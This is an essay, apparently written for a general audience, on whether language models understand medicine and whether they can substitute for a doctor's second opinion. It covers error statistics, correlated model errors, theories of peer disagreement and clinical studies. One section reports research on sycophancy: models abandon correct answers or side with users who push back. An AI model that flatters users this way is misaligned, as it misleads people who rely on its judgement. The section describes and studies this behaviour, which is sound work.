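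If understanding consists of abilities, patchy understanding is still a serious criticism. Alison Hills's list of abilities includes handling cases that are similar to the original but not the same, and GPT-4o's failure to find a rhyme shows that it lacked some of the abilities on the list. Errors also count directly against *robust competence*, the ability to keep succeeding when cases become unfamiliar or difficult. The linguist Tal Linzen told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Errors are not evidence about whether a model is conscious, because conscious people also make them, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla did.

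An error is weak evidence against understanding if it comes late in a long task and disappears when the model tries again. It is stronger evidence if it concerns a simple, central case and persists despite hints and rewording. For example, if a model still diagnoses Graves' disease after an examiner tells it that the patient's thyroid is underactive, however the examiner words the question, that is good evidence that it does not understand the disease.

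Improvement in newer models also complicates the argument. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught a quarter of the flawed solutions in Sun's test, and Claude Fable 5, from 2026, caught five-sixths. Anyone who took o1's result as proof that language models cannot follow an argument has to explain what changed. Critics can reply that developers may train their models on cases similar to the published failures, which would remove the known error without improving much else. Consistent with this, Utsho and colleagues found that better performance on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. A fair test of a new model would therefore use alterations that its developer had not seen and give the same questions to specialists to find out which errors they don't make.

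## If the answers are good, why ask whether the model understands?

A hospital with such a test could count a model's errors, compare them with its own specialists' errors, and leave the question of understanding to philosophers. Queloz and Beckmann's "indifferentists" would approve, and much of the AI industry already works this way. Neel Nanda, who helped analyse the addition network, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that machine learning has a "cultural tendency" to ignore what happens between a system's input and its output. This tendency developed because simple methods produced very good results when developers gave them huge amounts of data and computing power.

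### The case for trusting a record

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Some treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. In these cases, results were a better guide for doctors than theory.

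In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) describes a "Validation View", which holds that a doctor is justified in using an AI system's output, even if nobody can explain it, if the system has passed the kind of tests that medicine requires of drugs and devices. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is a similar precedent in biology. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold depends on complex statistical associations, and that "we don't know what they are, but they seem to work".

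The security researcher Nicholas Carlini applies this attitude to language models in the podcast episode *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). He says that if a model gives him the right answer every time, he doesn't much care whether it reasoned or "used a lookup table", so Block's list machine would satisfy him. He also thinks that people who argue about whether models reason usually just define the word differently.

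Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretable" has no precise meaning in the common demand that AI systems be interpretable rather than "black boxes". Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those aims, so Krishnan recommends discussing the aims directly.

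Krishnan criticizes the demand that *people* understand the model, which is different from asking whether the model understands medicine. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. A doctor can trust a colleague's grasp of thyroid disease without knowing how the colleague's brain works, and she can follow every step of a simple scoring rule that understands nothing. But Krishnan's reasoning also applies to the model's own understanding. If people care about that understanding only because they want reliable answers, they could measure reliability instead.

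### What a clean record leaves open

Nobody gets to see a model answer every time, as Carlini's remark requires. Suppose that a model has diagnosed 300 patients without a mistake. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only those error rates that would make the run less than 5 per cent likely. The rates that remain are those for which

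$$(1-p)^{300} \ge 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The model could therefore still be wrong about one patient in a hundred. As a rule of thumb, a model that makes no errors on a test could still have an error rate as high as three divided by the number of cases tested.

The record says even less about a rare disease. For a disease that affects one in 10,000 of the patients a model sees, the figures are:

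| Patients diagnosed without a mistake | Highest overall error rate still possible | Expected number with the disease | Chance that none had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 5% |

A model that missed this disease every time would probably still have a perfect record after 3,000 patients. If three out of 30,000 patients had the disease and the model diagnosed all three correctly, it could still miss up to 63 per cent of later cases, by the same calculation.

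Researchers can partly solve this problem by deliberately collecting rare cases. If specialist clinics supplied 300 patients with the disease and the model recognised it in all of them, it would probably miss no more than about 1 per cent of similar patients. But researchers have to choose in advance which rare cases to collect, and a patient who puzzles her doctor may have a combination of conditions that nobody thought to include.

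All these figures also depend on the next patient coming from the same population as the earlier ones. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can stop a system's success from carrying over to new settings. Carlini gives an example from chess, where some language models play well when they read a game in standard notation. He found two weaknesses that a thousand ordinary games would not have revealed. When he used the notation found in old chess books, a model wrote text that looked like moves but had nothing to do with the board. A model also played very strangely from a normal position if the pieces had got there through a series of absurd moves. It still usually made a legal move, but apparently it was continuing the game in the style of two terrible players.

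Carlini replies that nobody should expect a model to do well on material unlike its training data. That is a fair standard for judging a model, but it doesn't help a doctor who can't tell whether her patient is like the cases in the training data.

### Understanding as a sign of competence

People faced this problem with each other long before computers. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the concept of understanding developed to deal with it, a claim they call the *proxy hypothesis*. In any society that divides up its work, people have to decide whom to rely on. They want robust competence, but they usually see only a little of anyone's past work, mostly on routine cases, where brittle and robust competence look the same.

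An internal model of the subject is one thing that can make competence robust, and people can check for it fairly quickly. A senior doctor interviewing a new colleague can ask for an explanation, change a detail of the case, or bring up a difficult patient. She may learn more from a few minutes of this than from a long list of correct diagnoses. On the proxy hypothesis, when she concludes that the colleague understands thyroid disease, she is predicting how he will do with patients he hasn't met. Students can use the same judgement to choose whom to learn from, since someone who has grasped the principles of a subject can often pass them on.

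Some invented numbers show why a few well-chosen questions can be worth more than a long record. Suppose that a model with a sound grasp of a disease gets 99 per cent of unusual cases right, while a model that relies on shortcuts gets half of them right, and that both are equally good at routine cases. Someone who starts out thinking that a given model is equally likely to be of either kind learns nothing from 300 routine successes. But five unusual cases, all answered correctly, multiply the odds that the model is sound by

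$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.5}\right)^5 \approx 30$$

and so raise the probability from 50 to about 97 per cent. The calculation only works if the examiner has found cases on which the shortcuts really do fail.

The historical part of the hypothesis is hard to test because nobody recorded why people first started talking about understanding. The practical advice doesn't depend on that history. Even an indifferentist could accept the advice, since answers to difficult questions are still outputs.

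### The concept under another name

Queloz and Beckmann's second argument is meant to show that people who try to avoid the concept of understanding end up using it anyway. They call it the *reintroduction argument*, and Queloz and Beckmann develop it through a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling patient:

1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust the model's diagnosis.
2. A purely mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it fits good and bad diagnoses equally well.
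3. She might say that the model only matches patterns. But then she has to separate patterns that follow the causes of the disease from superficial ones, which is very close to separating understanding from parroting.
4. A benchmark score is too coarse, because a model that relies on shortcuts and a model that doesn't could both score 95 per cent.
5. The model's record on similar patients would be better evidence. But which patients count as similar depends on what is causing this illness, and that is what she wants the model to tell her.
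6. She therefore has to ask what would make the model succeed on a new case. Would its answer change if the cause of the illness changed? Would it survive rewording? Does it fit with what the model says about complications and treatment? Philosophers have used each of these features to say what understanding is.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor is asking about understanding, whether or not she uses the word. Carlini provides some support for this. He prefers to talk only about inputs and outputs, but when he explains why legal chess moves impressed him, he says the model must contain something that is "accurately modeling the world".

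However, the claim about similar patients is too strong. The doctor can choose them by what she already knows, such as their symptoms, their age and the fact that they puzzled another doctor, and then look up what they turned out to have. This group may hide a smaller one on which the model does badly, but the same is true of the patients in a drug trial.

It also doesn't follow that the doctor must find out what makes the model succeed. Something about aspirin must be the same from one patient to the next for it to keep working, but doctors relied on the drug for decades without knowing what that was.

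Even a doctor who wants to know what is inside the model may be asking whether it will keep working in new conditions, rather than whether it understands medicine. An engineer inspecting a bridge asks the same kind of question. The bridge hasn't fallen down yet, but she still works out what would happen under a heavier load and looks for hidden corrosion.

Queloz and Beckmann have a reasonable answer to the bridge example. A bridge can stand up without representing anything, but a model that diagnoses unfamiliar cases probably needs some representation of how symptoms depend on diseases. They use "understanding" to mean having this kind of internal model of medicine. Someone who called that representation "evidence of reliability" instead would run the same tests and make the same decisions. So the argument shows that average scores are often not enough, but it doesn't show that anyone needs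 the word "understanding". It also gives no reason to ask about understanding in the sense that requires consciousness or contact with the world, because the doctor's decision doesn't depend on either.

### Machines whose abilities come apart

The proxy hypothesis raises a different difficulty, because the usual signs of understanding rely on abilities that tend to occur together in people but may not in a model. Queloz and Beckmann say it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show these signs consistently without an internal model of the subject. A colleague who explains Graves' disease well can probably also recognise it. But GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme that it could not follow, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used.

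This makes a good explanation much weaker evidence, but it affects unfamiliar cases and "what if" questions less, because they test the ability the doctor wants to rely on. But they have to be new to the model, and success on them is only weak evidence about other abilities.

A model may also serve one of the proxy's two uses and not the other. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding takes the form of simple principles partly because people have to display what they know and teach it to others. Training that rewards only accurate prediction doesn't require a machine to do either. They expect such training to produce *opaque understanding*, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. The best model for diagnosing thyroid disease might therefore be a poor teacher of it, worse than a less accurate model.

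The original reason for using a proxy is also weaker for machines. Testing a person on 10,000 cases would be impractical, but a model can work through that many overnight, and every copy of it will have the same abilities. The indifferentists therefore have a better case about machines than about people. Rare cases are still a problem, though, because somebody has to find thousands of patients whose diagnosis is known for certain.

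Queloz and Beckmann respond by looking for understanding inside the model, in what they call *sound circuitry*. These are mechanisms that mirror the subject closely enough to give reliable answers when they control the output. A model's understanding is *deep* if these mechanisms are accurate and general, and its *hold* is firm if they reliably take control when they should. The taxi network contained a good map but lost its place on detours, so its hold was weak.

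Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. Suppose researchers find a sound mechanism for diagnosing thyroid disease, and it stays inactive in a new case. The model isn't necessarily guessing, because a second, equally good mechanism may have produced the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann call assuming otherwise the *localisation fallacy*. An alarm that went off whenever the known mechanism was inactive would therefore wrongly flag some good diagnoses. A researcher's account of what a mechanism does may be plausible but wrong, as the theory behind radical mastectomy was, so it also has to be tested against the model's answers.

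### When a record is enough

A good track record can be enough when the task is narrow and the cases are common. A program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes does one job on fairly similar patients, and doctors can find out later whether it was right. If it has done well on thousands of patients like the next one, a doctor gains little by asking what it understands. But she would need new evidence if the clinic changed its camera or the developer replaced the model. A language model may also change a lot while keeping its name, so its earlier record may not apply to the current version.

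A model's track record matters less if someone can check each answer. Lean can verify a proof from a model that has never proved anything before, and biologists can test a predicted protein structure by experiment. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. His view makes most sense where such checks exist. Mitchell told the magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust the models, including in subjects where answers are hard to check.

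Evidence about a model's inner workings is most useful when the model could pass the available tests by using a shortcut. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital data, but only because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care. A model could have made excellent predictions on that data by repeating the pattern. If a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

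Looking at what the model had learned could reveal the mistake before any patients were put at risk. A defender of records can fairly say that the hospital should have tested the model on the decision it was going to make, but that test would have exposed patients to the risk. Evidence about what a model has learned can also help with rare diseases, for which a good record may take years to build. If researchers found that a model reached its diagnoses through features for the disease, and that changing those features changed the diagnoses in the right way, a hospital would have some reason to trust the model beyond the cases it had been tested on.

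Some decisions need an explanation that neither a model's track record nor a map of its mechanisms can supply. In an example Holm discusses, an AI system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Holm accepts that a good track record may justify the doctor's belief that the system is right. But the doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, and they can't properly discuss the recommendation if neither knows why this operation would be better than a smaller one. The patient may also care about things that no prediction takes into account, such as an activity that the operation would prevent. However, the reasons she needs are about her cancer and her options, so they could come from her doctor or published trials rather than from the system.

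A doctor treating a patient with a puzzling thyroid problem often has no record of how the model has done on similar cases and no way to look inside it. But if the model suggests Graves' disease, she can order a blood test for the antibodies that cause it, and the result will be just as informative even if the model was guessing.

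## What makes a second opinion worth having?

The antibody test helps the doctor because it can come out right when both she and the model are wrong. A colleague who sees the same patient can help in this way too. A second opinion is a further judgement on a case that somebody has already judged, and it can do four things:

- catch an error in the first judgement;
- show the first judge how confident to be;
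- supply reasons that she can check and argue with;
- share responsibility for the decision.

A blood test can do the first two without understanding the thyroid, so neither always requires understanding. But an adviser that has to diagnose any patient who comes in needs robust competence, and functional understanding may be the most likely way to get it. Reasons and responsibility are harder to get from something that understands nothing.

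### Errors caught and false alarms

Suppose the question is whether a patient has Graves' disease. The doctor gets it wrong with probability *e*<sub>1</sub> and her adviser with probability *e*<sub>2</sub>. The chance that both are wrong about the same patient is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if one person's errors have nothing to do with the other's, and positive if the two tend to go wrong on the same patients.

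Suppose the doctor is wrong about 20 per cent of patients and the adviser about 10 per cent. The formula then gives 0.02 + 0.12*r* as the share of patients both misjudge. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor misjudges 200. If *r* = 0, the adviser is also wrong about 20 of those 200 and right about the other 180, or 90 per cent. If *r* = 0.5, the adviser is wrong about 80 of them and right about 120, or 60 per cent. Both advisers are right about 90 per cent of all patients, so their overall accuracy can't distinguish them.

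A less accurate adviser can therefore catch more errors. The last row of this table describes one who is wrong twice as often, but independently of the doctor:

| Adviser | Doctor's 200 errors caught | False alarms | Errors that both make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time, *r* = 0 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, *r* = 0.5 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, *r* = 0 | 160 | 160 | 40 |

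The independent but less accurate adviser raises eight times as many false alarms (disputes of correct diagnoses) as the correlated one, but it also catches 40 more errors. Let *B* be the benefit of correcting an error and *c* the burden of settling a disagreement, for instance with a further test that is always right. The net benefit is 120*B* − 140*c* for the correlated adviser and 160*B* − 320*c* for the less accurate one, so the less accurate one is better if *B* is more than 4.5 times *c*. That is likely when the disease is dangerous and the test is a cheap blood test, but less likely when settling a disagreement requires surgery.

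The doctor needs a way to find out who is right when she and the adviser disagree. If she simply followed the adviser each time, she would be wrong about 10 per cent of patients with either of the first two advisers, and the correlation would make no difference.

Correlation also reduces what she can learn from agreement. On her own, she should be 80 per cent confident in her diagnosis. If the first adviser in the table agrees with her, she should be 97 per cent confident, because they are right in 720 of the 740 cases in which they agree. If the second adviser agrees, she should be only 91 per cent confident, barely more than if she had relied on that adviser alone.

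### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking models from different companies may not produce independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match only a third of the time. People would probably also match more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, errors were more similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, *e*<sub>2</sub> falls, but the correlation between one model's errors and another's may rise.

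Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

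When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the correlation was just as high on a second task with fixed right answers. People also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between four and six independent votes on the sentence tasks, which is better than the models.

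Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that mixing model families helps less than one would expect. They used probes inside 15 openly available models to detect whether each one treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which changing families does not necessarily lower.

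An examiner can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those are the cases most likely to mislead a doctor.

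For the doctor, however, the important correlation is between a model's errors and her own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for estimating this in ten sets of human and AI judgements, on tasks that include spotting skin cancer and fake videos. The people were wrong in about 31 per cent of cases and the AI systems in 23 per cent. Both were wrong in about 10 per cent, compared with the 7 per cent expected if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of roughly 0.15, much lower than between Kohli's models. It may not hold for a doctor and a language model, because many of the people were not experts, several of the systems were simple classifiers, and a language model was trained on the textbooks that the doctor learned from.

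### Advisers that agree too easily

A model can also copy the doctor's error because she has told it her opinion. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user *sycophancy*. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that just asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the wording. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

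Even the best adviser in the table would lose much of its value if it heard the doctor's diagnosis first and agreed with her half the times it would otherwise have disagreed. It would catch 90 of her 200 errors rather than 180. When it agreed with her, the diagnosis would be right only 87 per cent of the time instead of 97, and she could not tell which agreements it would have given without hearing her diagnosis. *A Rational Analysis* also notes that people trusted sycophantic models more.

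The obvious remedy is for the doctor to ask for the model's diagnosis before telling it hers. She should also settle on her own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor who sees the machine's answer early could "reverse-engineer" her own to fit it.

Sycophancy is harder to train out of a model because a good adviser should change its mind for good reasons. The doctor wants the model to revise its diagnosis when she mentions a new blood result, but not when she just sounds sure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that these two kinds of revision are closely connected. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim from a source described as reliable, models more often sided with the source. The paper warns that reducing sycophancy could make models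 less responsive to information in general.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without losing much factual accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of attention heads carried the user's stated opinion to the point where the model retrieved its answer. Switching off these heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But a model can keep its factual accuracy and still become worse at taking in new evidence. The effect of asking "Are you sure?" also worked through different heads, so developers would have to address it separately.

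### What to do when the two disagree

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule for using AI in diagnosis. If the system's diagnosis matches the doctor's, nobody needs to do anything more, but if it contradicts hers, she must consult another doctor.

Berger and colleagues tested a similar rule using judgements that people had already made. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided any disagreement. On all ten datasets, this produced more accurate decisions than showing one person the AI's answer and letting them decide, with an average gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The rule required a second person in between 22 and 49 per cent of cases, so part of the gain came from extra human work.

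The single decision-makers did worse mainly because they ignored good advice. They switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Rosenbacke (2025) calls rejecting good advice a "true conflict" error, and giving up a right answer because of bad advice a "false conflict" error.

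Tie-breakers had the opposite weakness. They sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time but rejected an incorrect one only 47 per cent of the time, perhaps because cases that mislead one person and an AI often mislead other people too. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right more often than not. It did worse than explained AI advice in three comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and a tie-breaker was therefore close to guessing.

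Neither rule addresses cases in which the doctor and the system agree but are both wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues call this "false confirmation" in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, since two judges can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. If so, a second doctor would have to look at every case and the AI would save no time, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule.

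Agreement can mislead, as they say, but a second doctor's time is much better spent on disagreements. With the first adviser in the table, the doctor is wrong in 69 per cent of disagreements and 3 per cent of agreements. Even with the correlated adviser, the figures are 86 and 9 per cent. A hospital could also have somebody recheck a random sample of the agreed cases, which would be the only way to find out how many errors the doctors and the system share.

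Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that some disagreements have no single right answer for a tie-breaker to find. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, would rather monitor the clot. Each plan is meant to avoid a different risk. A third opinion would take time and might add a third plan. The doctor might do better to treat the disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty and choose a short course of blood thinners. The formula for shared errors doesn't help much here, because it assumes that either the doctor or the AI system is wrong.

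### Evidence or opinion

Philosophers have long debated how people should respond when an equal disagrees with them. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* defines an epistemic peer as, roughly, somebody who has the same evidence as you and is as good at evaluating it. Conciliationists hold that you should become less confident when a peer disagrees. Their opponents think you may sometimes stand firm. Some have pronounced conciliationism dead, but Justin defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

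Probability supports conciliation in simple cases. If two equally accurate doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right in half of such cases, however correlated their errors are. Neither can claim better odds because she rechecked her reasoning and found it convincing, since the other could do the same. Conciliationists therefore usually add an independence principle, under which you must judge the other person's reliability without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question.

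The reason disagreement should lower your confidence matters when the second opinion comes from an AI. David Christensen compares peers to thermometers. If two equally good thermometers give different readings, you should trust each one less, and this doesn't depend on thermometers having thoughts. Fabienne Peter argues instead that peers are accountable to each other, so a peer's disagreement places an obligation on you that a thermometer's reading does not. A machine can easily serve as a source of evidence in Christensen's sense, but it may not be able to take part in the mutual accountability Peter describes.

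Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, side with Christensen. They argue that learning a peer disagrees is like learning somebody has given you a drug that impairs reasoning. Both are evidence that you may have made a mistake, and no relationship is needed to explain why you should take them seriously. They add that people should conciliate even with peers who are absent and can't hold anyone to account.

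Kempt and Nagel are closer to Peter. They say that a doctor cannot have a peer disagreement with an AI system, because doctors settle disagreements by exchanging reasons, and a system that only processes data can't take part. Its output can count as evidence but not as a second opinion. They imagine a doctor whose colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

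That may be right about whose decision it is, but the doctor would be reckless to ignore what the colleague said. The colleague's death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct, so the doctor should lose just as much confidence in her own. Unlike a living colleague, an adviser who can't answer for a judgement can't discuss the case or share responsibility for it, but can still catch errors and affect how confident the doctor should be.

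Some patients make the same distinction as Kempt and Nagel. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, one patient said that an AI recommendation would be "just data", like the output of a heart monitor, because a second opinion has to come from another person. Other patients disagreed. The clinicians interviewed in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* variously compared an AI second opinion to one from a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert colleague.

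### Reasons and responsibility

Kempt and Nagel's claim that a machine won't respond to reasons predates language models that doctors can argue with, and it no longer fits the systems people use. A doctor can now ask why a model suggested an inflamed thyroid, object that the gland isn't tender, and get a relevant reply. But the reply may not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, as the experiments on chains of thought showed, and the model may change its diagnosis in response to a bad objection.

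A reason that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still be useful if the doctor can check it. If the reason given is that an inflamed gland would take up little iodine, for example, the doctor can order a scan. But explanations don't always help people choose. Among the expert dermatologists in Berger's dataset, those who got explanations with the AI's advice were no more accurate than those who got the advice alone. Reasons are worth having if they help the doctor tell good advice from bad. To supply such reasons reliably, an adviser has to pick out what matters in the case, answer objections and say what would change its advice. These abilities make up most of functional understanding. It is hard to see what consciousness would add to the reasons themselves.

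Responsibility is different because understanding alone is never enough for it. A medical student might understand Graves' disease in every sense and still have no authority to sign off on a diagnosis. Legal liability doesn't require the adviser to understand anything, since a laboratory can be liable for a faulty blood test. Anyone who thinks moral responsibility requires consciousness will deny that an unconscious model could bear any. But Kempt and Nagel point out that even when a human gives the second opinion, legal responsibility mostly stays with the doctor in charge.

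Patients seem to want a physician to remain responsible for the diagnosis. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. The physicians agreed that they were responsible, but noted that they would have to answer for systems whose design they do not control. A hospital or developer could take on some of that liability by contract, but a contract can't replace a colleague who has looked at the patient and would feel bad about being wrong. People may reasonably value having such a colleague even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

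### A test for substitution

These functions suggest a definition that researchers can test. A system *substitutes for a second opinion*, for a stated kind of case and a stated group of first judges, if using it in place of a qualified colleague meets four conditions:

1. The final decisions are at least as good, counting both the errors that remain and the cost of settling disagreements.
2. When the first judge and the system agree, they are wrong no more often than the first judge and the colleague are when they agree.
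3. First judges can tell the system's good advice from its bad advice at least as well as they can with a colleague's.
4. An identifiable person or institution answers for the decision.

For the first condition, let *M* be the share of cases in which the final decision is wrong and *D* the share that lead to a disagreement, with costs *a* and *c*. The system passes if

$$aM_{\text{system}} + cD_{\text{system}} \le aM_{\text{colleague}} + cD_{\text{colleague}} + \delta$$

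where *δ* is a small margin that the testers fix in advance. They can test the third condition by counting how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, as Berger and colleagues did. The fourth is a matter of how the hospital organises its work. None of the four mentions understanding, though a system without functional understanding would probably struggle with the third.

The definition is stricter than a comparison of accuracy. Suppose the colleague is the less accurate but independent adviser in the table, and the system is the more accurate but correlated one. When the system and the doctor agree, they are wrong in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the doctor and her colleague, so the system fails the second condition. Real colleagues also share some of each other's errors because they trained in similar ways, so testers have to measure the colleague's correlation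 with the first judge as well as the system's.

Such a test needs many cases, because only the first judge's mistakes show whether an adviser can catch them. If doctors are wrong about 20 per cent of 1,000 patients, the testers have 200 errors and can measure a catch rate of 90 per cent to within about four percentage points. If doctors are wrong about 2 per cent, the testers have only 20 errors, and the margin grows to about 13 points.

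In a clinic with no colleague to ask, the alternative to using the system is having no second opinion at all, so a system that fails this test could still be well worth using.

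## How well do AI systems serve as second opinions in medicine?

Most studies of medical AI measure whether a system gives the right diagnosis. Fewer measure whether a doctor makes better decisions after consulting it, and very few track whether her patients do better. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, because doctors can ignore a correct diagnosis and many patients recover whatever diagnosis they are given.

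### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared a language model with doctors on real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and two senior doctors each gave second opinions at three points: on arrival, when staff decide how urgent a case is (triage); after an emergency doctor's first assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each opinion was a list of possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and a score of 4 or 5 meant that a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. In the first version of the paper, which covered 79 patients, these were the shares of lists that scored 4 or 5:

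| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version that the journal Science published in April 2026 covers 76 patients. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, o1's diagnosis at triage was exactly or nearly right for 67.1 per cent of them, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 per cent for the two doctors. That is 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors, a lead of nine patients over the better doctor. At admission, when more information was available, the lead had shrunk to three of the original 79 patients.

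The scorers had little chance to favour either side. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI system, one couldn't tell 83.5 per cent of the time and the other couldn't tell 84.6 per cent of the time. When they guessed, the first was usually right and the second was usually wrong.

This is good evidence that o1 was accurate. It is unlikely to have seen these patients' private records in training, so memorisation is a much less likely explanation for its accuracy than it was for the medical exam questions that Bedi and colleagues altered. But the percentages don't show how many of the doctors' errors o1 would have caught. At triage, the better doctor was wrong about 34 of the 76 patients and o1 about 25. If the doctor was also wrong about all 25 of those patients, o1 caught only nine of the doctor's errors. If they were never wrong about the same patient, o1 caught all 34. The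 other doctor could have caught anywhere from none to all of the 34, so the totals don't show whether o1 could replace a colleague.

Nobody treated a patient on the basis of o1's lists, so the study did not measure the effect on care. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often more concerned with who needs treatment first and where to send them than with the exact diagnosis. The model also received only text, so its input included a patient's enlarged thyroid only if somebody had felt the neck and written it down.

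Another experiment in the same paper used 20 teaching cases. Graders gave perfect scores for written reasoning to 78 of 80 answers from o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, and to 28 of 80 from senior doctors. But at triage the model was not significantly better than the doctors at listing dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed, and overlooking one is the error a second opinion most needs to catch. The experiment had too few cases to rule out a real advantage.

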